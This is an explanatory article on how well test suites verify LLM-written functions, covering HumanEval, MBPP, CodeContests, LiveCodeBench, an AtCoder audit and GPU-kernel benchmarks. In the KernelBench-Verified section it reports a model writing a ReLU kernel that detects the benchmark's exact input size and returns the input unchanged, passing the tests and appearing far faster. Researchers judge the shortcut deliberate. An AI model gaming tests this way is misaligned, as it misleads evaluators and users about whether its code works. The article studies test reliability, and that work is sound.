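# Grading LLM-Generated Functions: One Test Case or a Suite of Many Inputs

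## What a passing test case shows

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write much of their code as functions. A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns an output. For instance, it might take a year and return whether it is a leap year. The usual way to judge such a function is to run it on some chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Researchers do this to rank models on coding benchmarks, and many developers do it before using generated code. Companies also train models on the results. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the model writes a program, a machine runs it on test cases the model has not seen, and programs that pass earn a reward.

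In each of these settings, people see correct outputs on a few inputs and infer that the function is correct in general. The strength of that inference depends on which inputs they chose and on how the function fails if it is incorrect.

### Grading by execution

Until about 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, an implementation assumed to be correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark, Chen, Tworek and colleagues objected that many programs with different text compute the same thing. They found that BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, often scored their model's incorrect programs higher than its correct ones, so they instead counted a function as correct if it passed a set of tests.

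*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) defines correctness as adherence to the problem specification and calls test execution the standard way to verify it, in benchmarks and in practice. By that definition, a function must behave correctly on every input the specification covers, but test execution checks only the inputs that were run.

A copy of the HumanEval grading program on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, joins the prompt (the function's first line and a description of the task), the code the model wrote to complete it, and the test code. It adds a line that applies the tests to the function, runs the combined program under a time limit, and records "passed", "timed out" or "failed". One wrong output is enough for "failed". Chen and colleagues ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine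 and the network, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a generated program will do.

A *test case* is one input together with either the output a correct function must produce or a check its output must pass. A *test suite* is the set of test cases that a function must pass to count as correct. The *input domain* is all the inputs on which the task statement requires the function to work, and it is nearly always far larger than the suite. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as using a finite set of test cases selected from a domain that is usually infinite. Even a finite domain can be too large to test completely. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion test cases a second would take nearly six centuries.

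Testing also requires a way to decide whether each output is right, which testers call an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the program under test. It may be a list of expected outputs, a reference solution that runs on the same inputs, a property the output must have (such as being in ascending order), or a person. The paper measures all of these against a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but says that nobody can know the ground truth in any but the most trivial cases.

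A wrong function is rarely wrong on every input. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines the *failure rate* as the proportion of all possible inputs on which a program fails. Some inputs come up much more often than others in use, so a better definition is the probability that the function gives a wrong output on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For a given distribution, each function has a fixed failure rate, but the person grading it does not know what it is.

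### One input fits many functions

Suppose a task asks for a function f of two whole numbers, and the suite contains a single test case, f(2,2) = 4. Addition, multiplication and exponentiation all pass, since 2 + 2, 2 × 2 and 2² all equal 4. A function that always returns 4 also passes. If the task asked for one of these four functions, the test case can't distinguish it from the other three. The input (3,2) distinguishes all four, because addition gives 5, multiplication 6, exponentiation 9, and the constant function 4.

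If the task asked for exponentiation, a suite with both f(2,2) = 4 and f(3,2) = 9 looks much better, but a function that squares its first argument and ignores the second would still pass. An input such as (2,3) catches that function, because 2³ is 8 and 2² is 4. For any finite list of inputs that leaves part of the domain untried, some function gives the right answer on the whole list and a wrong answer elsewhere. Each further input rules out particular wrong functions, so its value depends on whether a model is likely to write them.

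Teachers of software testing use nearly the same example. *Mutation Testing*, a university lecture (Gargantini, 2026), tests a function `power` with the single test case power(2,2) = 4, then alters the function so that it throws an exception whenever the exponent is zero. The altered function still passes that test case but fails power(2,0) = 1. In the course text *Mutation testing*, the error is a multiplication sign in place of a division sign, which the input (1,1) misses and the input (3,2) catches. Both (1,1) and (2,2) are weak inputs because different operations give the same result on them.

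A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If the input is in the function's domain and the expected output is right, one wrong output proves the function wrong. A pass only rules out the functions that would have got that input wrong.

### A leap-year function tested on 2024

A slightly more realistic task is to write a function that takes a Gregorian year and returns true if it is a leap year and false otherwise. Suppose the only test case is 2024, for which the right answer is true.

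The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* states that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. So 1900 and 2100 are not leap years, but 2000 is. The pattern repeats every 400 years, with 97 leap years in each cycle. Failure rates can therefore be calculated exactly if every year in the cycle counts equally.

A leap-year function that always returns true passes on 2024, but it is wrong for the 303 years in every 400 that are not leap years, or about 76%. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 also passes. It returns true for 100 years in every 400 instead of the correct 97, so it is wrong for 0.75% of years. Both functions get the same grade from this suite, although the first is useless and the second is correct for every year most users will live through.

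| Function | 2024 | 2023 | 2100 | 2000 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | right | wrong | wrong | right | 303 in 400 |
| Divisible by 4 | right | right | wrong | right | 3 in 400 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | right | right | right | wrong | 1 in 400 |
| Full rule | right | right | right | right | 0 |

The table adds one more plausible mistake, a function that excludes all century years, including the one in four that are leap years. Four well-chosen years are enough to distinguish the full rule from all three wrong functions. Randomly chosen years are much less effective. The always-true function has a 24% chance of passing on one random year, so a pass on even one is fair evidence that a function isn't always-true. The divisible-by-4 function passes on a random year 99.25% of the time, so a good chance of catching it requires testing several hundred random years.

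Whether a function is correct depends on the input domain, which task statements often don't specify. If the task statement asked only for years from 1901 to 2099, the divisible-by-4 function would be correct, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year. A grader who failed it on 2100 would be enforcing a requirement that the task didn't contain.

### Task 58 of HumanEval

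Task 58 of the HumanEval benchmark asks for a function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) describes a ChatGPT solution that looked fine and passed every test case in the benchmark's suite. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returned [2, 3], and for [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], it returned [2, 3, 4]. But on a new input, where both lists were [6, 8, 1], it returned [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

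The code, which Liu and colleagues print in full, converts both lists to sets, takes their intersection, and sorts the result. It then converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list before returning it, presumably to remove duplicates, though none remain. Python's sets have no guaranteed order, so this last conversion can undo the sorting.

The function returned the benchmark's examples in the right order because of how the standard Python interpreter stores small sets. A set this small has eight slots, and, collisions aside, a whole number goes into the slot that matches its remainder when divided by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in ascending order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. The function therefore gives the right answer, by accident, whenever the common elements are all between 0 and 7. A tester who makes up short lists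 of small numbers, as people do, may try dozens of them without finding the error.

HumanEval's suites were small, which made such accidents more likely to go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues count a mean of 9.6 test cases per task over its 164 tasks, with a median of 7 and a minimum of 1. The mean flatters the benchmark somewhat: four tasks, adding two numbers among them, compare the function with a reference solution on more than 100 random inputs, and without those four the mean is 7.3. (Chen and colleagues give 7.7 in the original paper.)

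MBPP, a Google benchmark from the same year, used three test cases for each of its 974 tasks. Austin, Odena and colleagues, who introduced it in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), asked crowdworkers to write a problem, a solution and three test cases. One of the tasks is to remove the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. No string in its test cases contains the character more than twice, and Austin and colleagues found that every solution they sampled from their best model passed by deleting all occurrences.

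Neither benchmark is still useful for measuring what good models can do. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses both but acknowledges that they are relatively easy by 2025 standards. Researchers now often run them alongside extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. These add an average of 754 and 104 test cases per task, respectively, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Models' scores on HumanEval fell when Liu and colleagues extended it.

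Larger suites have this weakness too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gave a coding agent the problem statement and one reference solution for each of a large set of programming problems, and had it look for inputs that the official suites had missed. Among 20,375 submissions, the agent found 589 that were wrong although the official suite had accepted them. Pooling the findings of five agents raised the number to 906, which is a minimum because it includes only errors that at least one agent demonstrated.

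### Wrong functions accepted, correct functions rejected

A test suite can accept a wrong function or reject a correct one, and the causes differ. With a perfect oracle and only valid inputs, a suite never rejects a correct function, but it can still accept a wrong one if it lacks the inputs on which that function fails. False rejections come from a mistake in the suite: a wrong expected output, an input outside the domain, or a check that requires one particular answer where the task allows several.

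In the leap-year task, for example, a function might use the Julian calendar's rule for years before the Gregorian reform of 1582. Under that rule, every fourth year was a leap year, including 1500. The function is historically correct, but it fails a suite that applies the Gregorian rule to all years. Whether that is a false rejection depends on what the task statement said about early dates.

Test suites that reject correct solutions are common in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports running the suites in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of those solutions failed. Some problems allowed several valid outputs, but the suite accepted only one. In other cases, a program had generated inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the statement promised a positive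 integer.

Test suites written by models can catch nearly all wrong solutions and still reject most correct ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models of several sizes wrote suites from a task description alone. Most of these models' suites caught between 94% and 99.8% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Most false rejections came from suites that rejected even the reference solution. Among suites that accepted it, the false rejection rate was below 5%, so running a known correct solution through a new suite is a simple first check.

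The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct functions that fail the suite, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong functions that pass it. The *wrong share among accepted* is the share of passing functions that are wrong. A person with a passing function would want this third figure, because it measures how likely the function is to be wrong and the other two do not.

For example, suppose a suite has a false acceptance rate of 10% and never rejects a correct function. Three models of different ability each write 1,000 functions for it to grade.

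| Model | Correct functions | Wrong functions | Wrong functions that pass | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 900 | 90 | 90 of 190, or 47% |
| Middling | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 of 550, or 9% |
| Strong | 900 | 100 | 10 | 10 of 910, or 1% |

The suite is equally strict in all three rows, but only about half of the weak model's passing functions are correct, compared with nearly all of the strong model's. False rejections also matter. If the suite also rejected half of the correct functions, it would accept 250 correct functions and 50 wrong ones from the middling model, and the wrong share would rise from 9% to 17%.

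The example assumes a 10% false acceptance rate for every model, which favours strong models. The rate actually depends on what kind of wrong functions a model writes. For example, a leap-year suite that tests only 2023 and 2024 rejects a function that always returns true, but accepts one that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. A larger share of better models' mistakes are probably subtle, so the same suite would have a higher false acceptance rate on their output.

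Papers use the phrase "false positive rate" for both quantities, so the denominator needs checking. In Chambon and colleagues' paper, it is the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests, which is the false acceptance rate. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on a DeepMind system for solving competition problems, uses the phrase for the wrong share among accepted solutions and reports 30% for HumanEval. The researchers took 50 problems on which their model had passed the tests, read one passing solution for each, and counted the wrong ones. The model was small and had up to 200 attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, a weak model has many chances to produce a wrong function that happens to pass, so the 30% reflects that model and procedure as much as HumanEval's tests.

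## Judging how far a small test set overstates correctness

The 30% figure for HumanEval came from people reading code. More often, researchers grade the same functions twice, first with the small suite and then with a stronger check, such as a much larger suite or the tests that a contest site hides from contestants. If the stronger check is right, any function that fails it after passing the small suite was wrongly accepted.

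If a share *c* of the functions is correct, and the small suite accepts all of those plus a share *a* of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate), the share that passes is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, which overstates correctness by (1 − *c*)*a*. A lax suite may barely overstate the score of a model that rarely makes mistakes, because there are few wrong functions to accept. The stronger check will usually miss some wrong functions too, so the measured overstatement is a lower bound unless that check also rejects correct functions.

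Some studies report how far the score falls, some report the false acceptance rate, and others report the share of accepted functions that are wrong. These percentages often look comparable when they aren't.

### HumanEval with 80 times as many test cases

In 2023, Liu and colleagues used a program to generate new inputs for HumanEval, raising the average number of test cases per task from 9.6 to 764.1, and re-graded functions from 26 models. GPT-4's pass@1, the expected share of tasks for which a single generated function passes the whole suite, fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%.

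For these scores, each model wrote one function per task, so the percentages can be converted into counts out of 164. If we treat HumanEval+ as correct, we can use those counts to calculate both error rates of the original tests.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Wrong functions | Wrong functions the original tests accepted | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
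| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 39 | 20 (51%) | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 60 | 16 (27%) | 13% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 85 | 70 | 94 | 15 (16%) | 18% |
| StarCoder 15B | 56 | 48 | 116 | 8 (7%) | 14% |

The original tests caught 108 of StarCoder's 116 wrong functions, but only 19 of GPT-4's 39. For these four models, the false acceptance rate rises steeply with the model's ability, while the share of accepted functions that are wrong stays between 13% and 18%. Stronger models write fewer wrong functions, but a larger share of those pass the tests, and here the two effects roughly cancel.

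Some of GPT-4's 20 functions may not be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many task descriptions are vague about which inputs are valid or how to handle exceptions, and that a capable model can fail because its interpretation of the task differs from the test writer's. A larger suite contains more unusual inputs, so a function based on a reasonable interpretation is more likely to fail.

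The new tests also changed the ranking of models. On the original tests, two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored 73.2% and 71.3%, no better than ChatGPT's 73.2%. On HumanEval+, they scored 64.6% (106 of 164 functions) and 67.1% (110), ahead of ChatGPT's 63.4% (104). Two other reversals, between much weaker models, each depend on a single function. With only 164 tasks, differences this small could easily reverse on a different set of tasks, so the rankings are better evidence that the original tests could not separate these models than that the new order is right.

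The paper's largest figure, a 28.9% reduction, is relative to the original score and applies to pass@100, where a model gets 100 attempts at a task and solves it if any attempt passes. More attempts can widen or narrow the overstatement. For a small model, CodeGen-2B, the gap between its scores on the two suites was 3.3 percentage points with one attempt and 11.0 with 100, because it had more chances to write wrong code that passed the smaller suite. For ChatGPT, the gap shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9, because at least one of its 100 attempts was usually right.

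Models that solve nearly all of these tasks can't have a gap as large as GPT-4's 12 points. A model that scores 95% on HumanEval+ could gain at most 5 points from weaker tests. New evidence of how much small test suites overstate correctness has to come from harder problems.

### AlphaCode's hand-checked solutions

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the researchers estimated how often accepted solutions were wrong in several sets of problems, using the same method as for HumanEval. Among the "solved" problems they checked, 60% had a wrong solution in APPS, an earlier collection of programming problems, and 62% did in the first version of their own collection, CodeContests.

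They then generated more tests by altering existing inputs, such as by changing a number or swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it. The mean number of tests per problem rose from 12.4 to 203.7. They also removed validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output. After both changes, the wrong share was 4%.

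The generated tests account for only part of that fall, because the researchers also dropped the problems with the weakest suites. The estimates are also rough, since each comes from 50 solutions. The 4% figure represents two wrong solutions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 14%. The interval for 62% is about 48% to 74%, so the improvement is real, but its size is uncertain.

The 4% also leaves out slow programs. Competition problems set a time limit, and a correct but inefficient program exceeds it on large inputs. The share of solutions that were either wrong or too slow fell only from 88% to 46%. The new tests came from small changes to existing inputs, which would do little to produce the large inputs that expose slow code.

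### A 2026 sample of 300 problems

Chambon and colleagues re-examined CodeContests in 2026 and found that many of its suites were still weak. After re-running the human solutions, they drew 300 of the remaining problems at random and could generate new correctness tests for 257 of them. They then ran the old and new tests on Python programs that people had submitted to these problems and checked which wrong submissions each suite accepted.

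The mean false acceptance rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. AlphaCode's 4% is the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, measured only on problems that had passed a filter, so the results don't conflict.

The mean describes a typical suite poorly here. The median false acceptance rate was only 0.60% before the new tests and zero after. But 43 of the 257 suites had accepted more than a fifth of the wrong programs, and eight still did with the new tests. On one problem with 7,627 wrong submissions, the original tests accepted 71% of them.

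The new tests also failed programs that the collection counted as correct. Their mean pass rate fell from 99.99% to 89.98% before the researchers removed any faulty tests. On one problem, the false acceptance rate fell from 53% to 5%, and all 192 correct programs still passed. On another, it fell from 41% to 3%, but only a quarter of the supposedly correct programs still passed.

A supposedly correct program might fail a new test because the program has a bug or because the test is invalid. In one case the researchers inspected, a valid test exposed a bug that the original judge had missed. In others, the generated inputs broke the problem's rules, so failing them was not evidence of a bug. The raw fall from 8.27% to 2.11% includes rejections of both kinds, and a suite that rejected every program would bring the rate to zero. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed suspect tests, then dropped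 any problem on which more than 25% of the supposedly correct programs still failed.

### LiveCodeBench and outside judges

LiveCodeBench is a benchmark built from recent programming-contest problems, with far more tests per problem than HumanEval originally had. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, one of the sites the problems come from. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of these passing solutions for medium problems and 40% for hard problems.

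They also built stronger suites for 101 problems from another contest site, AtCoder, using people's correct and incorrect submissions. With 40 tests per problem, LiveCodeBench's suites rejected 78.85% of known wrong submissions and the new ones rejected 93.44%, so the false acceptance rate fell from about 21% to 6.6%. The new suites may have had an advantage because they were built using wrong submissions. Models' mean pass@1 fell by 9.56% relative to their LiveCodeBench scores, and two models swapped ranks.

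*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a 6.5% "false-positive rate" for LiveCodeBench, measured on 101 examples, and cites Ma et al. for a method in which people and language models build tests together. The figure very probably comes from the comparison above, where 100% minus 93.44% is 6.56%. If so, the 101 examples are problems rather than solutions, and 6.5% is the false acceptance rate of the strengthened suites. The rate for LiveCodeBench's own suites was about three times as high.

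The same paper compares this figure with a much lower one of its own. Its researchers gave models programs with deliberately inserted bugs to repair. They then submitted 216 of the repaired programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, which rejected four, or 1.85% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 4.7%). This is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so it isn't comparable with the 6.5%. The 20% and 40% from Ma and colleagues are a fairer comparison because they measure the same quantity with the same outside judge.

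The researchers think the rate is low because a repair starts from an almost correct program, which leaves less room for error. The four rejected programs were, on average, more heavily rewritten than the accepted ones, which fits this explanation, but four cases are weak evidence. The rate may also be low simply because most repairs are correct. If so, only a small share of accepted repairs would be wrong even with a mediocre test suite.

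### The AtCoder audit

The studies so far mostly compare weak suites with better ones. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* tested the official suites of AtCoder, a contest site. Experts write these suites, and other researchers often treat them as ground truth. The researchers chose 106 problems of medium difficulty, each with a single correct output for every input. For each problem, they took the first 200 C++ submissions that AtCoder had accepted, or all of them if there were fewer. This gave 20,375 submissions, about 9% of the accepted C++ submissions to those problems.

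For each problem, a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, received the problem statement and one correct solution and wrote up to 50 test inputs. It could not see the official tests or the submissions it was checking. The expected output for each input was the one produced by most of eight accepted human solutions. The solution the agent had seen was one of the eight, but no single solution could decide the vote.

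The agent's suites failed 746 submissions that had not given a wrong answer or crashed on the official suites. The researchers then looked for reasons to discard each finding.

| After this step | Submissions remaining |
|---|---|
| Comparing the agent's suites with the official ones | 746 |
| Removing submissions that the official tests stop for slowness | 736 |
| Removing failures that did not recur when run again | 729 |
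| Checking the expected output against more accepted solutions | 604 |
| Allowing for small rounding differences in decimal answers | 589 |

The check in the fourth row removed the most apparent failures. For each disputed input, the researchers compared the outputs of 80 accepted submissions, and in 125 cases the majority output matched that of the submission that had supposedly failed. All but two of these cases came from one problem, where a vote among all 200 accepted submissions in the sample confirmed the correction. Without the wider vote, more than a sixth of the repeatable failures would have been correct outputs marked wrong because of an error in the expected output.

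A submission can also fail because the input breaks the problem's rules. To exclude this, the researchers had a language model write an input checker for each problem from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs that had caused failures. They used a checker only if it accepted every official input and rejected an empty one. All 589 submissions failed on at least one input that the checkers accepted. The researchers also tested a sample of the checkers on 416 malformed or rule-breaking inputs, and the checkers rejected all of them.

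As a last check, they had a model write new solutions to the problems without seeing the expected outputs or the code of the submissions that had given wrong answers. On one problem, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the problem statement as the faulty submissions, and a brute-force calculation showed that both were wrong. They settled such disputes without overturning any expected output. Of the 589 submissions, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed.

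Four other agents went through the same procedure, and each found between 514 and 597 wrong submissions. Together the five found 906, including 317 that Codex had missed. Illegal inputs were a much bigger problem in this larger set, and the researchers dropped 1,094 submissions that had failed only on such inputs. One of the researchers then checked a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none.

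One agent's tests showed that at least 2.9% of the accepted submissions were wrong, and the combined tests of all five agents raised that minimum to 4.4%. Codex's tests alone found errors in submissions to 74 of the 106 problems, and very few of the faulty programs were near copies of one another.

The official suites and the agents' suites each caught errors that the other missed, which is why a second independent suite can find hundreds of errors without being stronger overall. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official suites caught 93.6% of the wrong answers and crashes in the comparison, and Codex's suites caught 93.0%. The official suites rejected 1,136 submissions that Codex's tests missed. The same number of random inputs caught 82.7%.

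People wrote all of these submissions, so the audit is evidence about suites rather than models. It shows that careful, expert-written suites accept wrong programs, and that benchmarks that use those verdicts as ground truth contain some errors. It can't show what share of a model's accepted programs would be wrong, since that depends on how often the model is right and what mistakes it makes. Contestants can also revise a rejected program and resubmit it, so some of these errors may have remained after several rounds of feedback from the judge.

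The same researchers examined model-written code in a separate experiment on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. Models made 1,964 attempts, of which 596 compiled and passed the sample tests in the problem statements. At least 63 of the 596, or 10.6%, were wrong.

### Most wrong programs fail early

That experiment can also support the more reassuring conclusion that a crude check catches most of the wrong programs a full suite would catch. The 1,368 attempts that failed to compile or failed a sample test were all wrong, which brings the total of known wrong programs to 1,431. The compiler and the samples, usually a single input file per problem, caught all but 63 of them, a false acceptance rate of about 4%.

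AlphaCode's results are more extreme. Its researchers ran each generated program on the example tests in the problem statement, typically one or two per problem, which removed about 99% of the programs. Chambon and colleagues also found a low median false acceptance rate, 0.60%, for the original CodeContests tests. Many wrong programs crash, print output in the wrong format or solve the wrong problem entirely, and almost any input will expose them.

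Even when a suite rejects nearly all wrong programs, most of the programs it accepts can still be wrong. Suppose a weak model writes a million programs for a hard problem and 100 of them are correct. If the suite accepts only one in 5,000 wrong programs, about 200 wrong programs pass along with the 100 correct ones, so two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong. AlphaCode's 62% came from a similar situation, with a small model and up to a million attempts per problem.

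When someone asks a good model for one function, a few tests will catch the hopeless failures, but the model rarely produces those. The tests seem much less reliable at catching near misses. HumanEval's original tests missed about half of GPT-4's wrong functions. Of the 63 Codeforces programs that had already passed the samples, one more input from a simple random generator caught 17.5% on average, and 50 such inputs caught 45%.

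### Why the overstatement varies

Small test sets tend to overstate correctness more on harder tasks. Models write more wrong functions for these tasks, and the tests have more conditions to cover, so a larger share of the wrong functions may pass. Ma and colleagues' wrong share of 20% on medium problems and 40% on hard ones fits this pattern, although those two figures alone can't separate the causes. Liu and colleagues found wrongly accepted functions for both easy and hard HumanEval tasks, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

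How far a suite overstates correctness also depends on the kind of mistakes the programs make. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors clustered tightly, while people's were much more varied. If several models make the same mistake and no input in the suite triggers it, all of their scores will be too high. On 15 inputs in the Codeforces experiment, more model-written programs gave the same wrong answer than gave the right one. A false acceptance rate measured on human submissions, as in the 300-problem study, may therefore be too high or too low for a given model.

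The quality of the original tests matters more than their number. APPS had about 21 tests per problem and HumanEval fewer than eight, but AlphaCode's researchers found that the share of accepted solutions that were wrong was twice as high on APPS, though on harder problems and with more attempts. Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by cutting HumanEval+ down to small suites and re-grading the same functions. With about 11 tests per task, chosen to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its 88.4% on the original HumanEval tests. With about 16 tests per task, chosen partly because other models' wrong functions had failed them, it scored 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full 764.

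Even within one collection, the average overstatement is a poor guide to any particular suite. Half of the suites in the 300-problem study already caught more than 99% of wrong programs, and the extra tests changed almost nothing for them. Someone grading a single function can't tell from the benchmark's average whether their suite is one of these or one of the 43 that accepted more than a fifth of wrong programs.

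## Finding where in the input range a function fails

A failure rate measures how often a function is wrong, but not on which inputs. The leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4 fails only in century years, so a tester who suspects those can catch the error with one or two inputs. It helps to know where errors tend to appear. Some appear on nearly every input, while others appear only at particular input sizes, for numbers of a particular sign or magnitude, or when several conditions coincide.

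Much of the recent evidence comes from GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processor, carries out thousands of small calculations at once, and a kernel is a function that runs on a GPU. A language model's computation consists mostly of kernels that multiply large arrays of numbers or apply a formula to every number in an array. Fast kernels save money but are hard to write, so researchers now have language models write them.

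Kernels suit this question because each input is an array of numbers, so a tester can change its size and its values separately. The expected output is also easy to get, since PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, has a trusted version of most operations. A kernel's output rarely matches PyTorch's exactly because of rounding, so tests accept any output within a small tolerance of PyTorch's.

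### Five random inputs or a hundred

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 kernel-writing problems. For each one, the benchmark runs the model's kernel and the PyTorch version on five random inputs and compares the outputs. All five inputs use the same array size, filled with different numbers.

To find out whether five inputs were enough, the researchers compared the verdicts from 5 inputs with those from 100 on 100 generated kernels. Of these, 27 failed to compile or crashed, and 4 returned an array of the wrong size. Another 19 gave wrong values on every input and the remaining 50 gave right values on every input, so no kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same agreement for kernels written for Huawei's and Google's AI chips, but gives no counts.

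Many wrong kernels, though not all, fail on almost every input. For example, many language models apply a formula called GELU to every number in an array. The formula includes a factor of one half, so a kernel that leaves out the half returns double the right value, and almost any input exposes the error.

But all 100 inputs for a problem had the same size and came from the same random generator. A kernel that fails only on inputs the generator never produces would pass no matter how many inputs were drawn. The experiment therefore shows that failure rates were close to either 0% or 100% under KernelBench's own distribution, but not how the 50 accepted kernels would behave on other inputs.

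Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested kernels on other kinds of input and estimated that KernelBench overstates the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They sampled three generated kernels for each of the 100 problems that involve a single operation, then asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to look for flaws in each kernel and write a test for every flaw it found. The flaws they had in mind included failures at other array sizes and memory layouts, neither of which KernelBench varies. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an automated kernel-writing system published by Lange and colleagues.

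The two results are compatible because Ouyang and colleagues added 95 inputs of the same kind, while Zhu and colleagues added new kinds of input and tested different kernels. Once a kernel has passed a few inputs from a narrow distribution, testing it on more inputs from that distribution adds little.

The 31 points may still overstate how many kernels were wrong. KernelBench gives the model the exact array sizes its kernel must handle, so a kernel that fails at another size may have done everything the task required. Zhu and colleagues don't break the figure down by type of failure, so readers can't subtract these cases.

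It is also doubtful that the faulty kernel they print as an example has the fault they describe. The kernel adds up a list of numbers by giving each thread (one of the GPU's parallel workers) a share, then combining the subtotals in pairs. Zhu and colleagues write that it reads uninitialised memory when there are more threads than numbers. In the printed code, though, every thread first stores a subtotal, which is zero if the thread has no numbers. The code does lose a subtotal if the number of threads isn't a power of two. With six threads, it combines six subtotals into three, adds the second of those to the first, and stops without adding the third. Whether the kernel ever runs with six threads depends on the code that launches it, which the paper leaves out.

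### Sign and magnitude

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the array sizes fixed and varied the values. They had seven models write kernels for KernelBench's problems, whose standard inputs they describe as random numbers between 0 and 1. They ran each kernel on four versions of those inputs and counted it as correct only if it passed all four.

| Version of the input | Errors it should expose |
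|---|---|
| Original | Basic mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that build up over larger values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow, and division by a very small variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that works only for positive numbers |

Rescaling can push an input outside the range on which the operation makes sense, so the researchers first ran the PyTorch version and dropped any input on which it crashed or returned an infinite or undefined value. That removed only 2 of 1,000 combinations of problem and version.

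The clearest failure involved ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has no effect on numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the array has the benchmark's exact size, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returns it unchanged. This kernel passed the standard tests and ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch because it did no computation. On the negated inputs, where every correct output is zero, its error was as large as 1.

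At any other size, the same program runs a proper ReLU kernel. A tester who varied only the size would therefore never catch the shortcut, and neither would one who drew more numbers between 0 and 1. Catching it takes a negative number in an array of exactly the expected size. (The prompt had shown the model how the benchmark generates its inputs, and Zhang and colleagues consider the shortcut deliberate.)

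A different random generator would have been enough to expose this error. The example task in Ouyang and colleagues' paper draws its numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are negative. With those numbers, a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged would fail the first test.

Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, may have come across two more cases. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write a kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single-operation problems and retried until each one passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the accepted kernels were empty. Narrow inputs seem to explain this better than the benchmark's tolerance, which the researchers blame. The two kernels were supposed to compute ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged, and hardtanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged. If the inputs lay between 0 and 1 and the surrounding program returned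 them unchanged, the output was exactly right and would have passed at any tolerance.

Inputs can also be useless because they all have the same right answer. Zhu and colleagues give the example of subtracting 2 from every number and then applying ReLU. If the numbers are between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a kernel that returns zeros without using its input passes, though it would fail on numbers above 2.

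For three of KernelBench's problems, no input would help find a failure. One of them reduces each row to its largest number, then subtracts the mean of what remains. Only one number remains, so the result is always zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, which is correct. The task is at fault, and Zhang and colleagues removed all three problems from the benchmark.

On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the standard inputs but failed on at least one of the four versions in their suite. The share of accepted kernels that were wrong is probably much lower, since a single bad kernel is enough to count a problem. The 14% also doesn't measure the fall in any model's score. Each model had five attempts per problem and got credit if any of them passed, and GPT-5.5 still solved 98.4% of problems under the stricter tests. The paper's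 headline result, that GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, is due more to a fairer speed comparison than to the new inputs.

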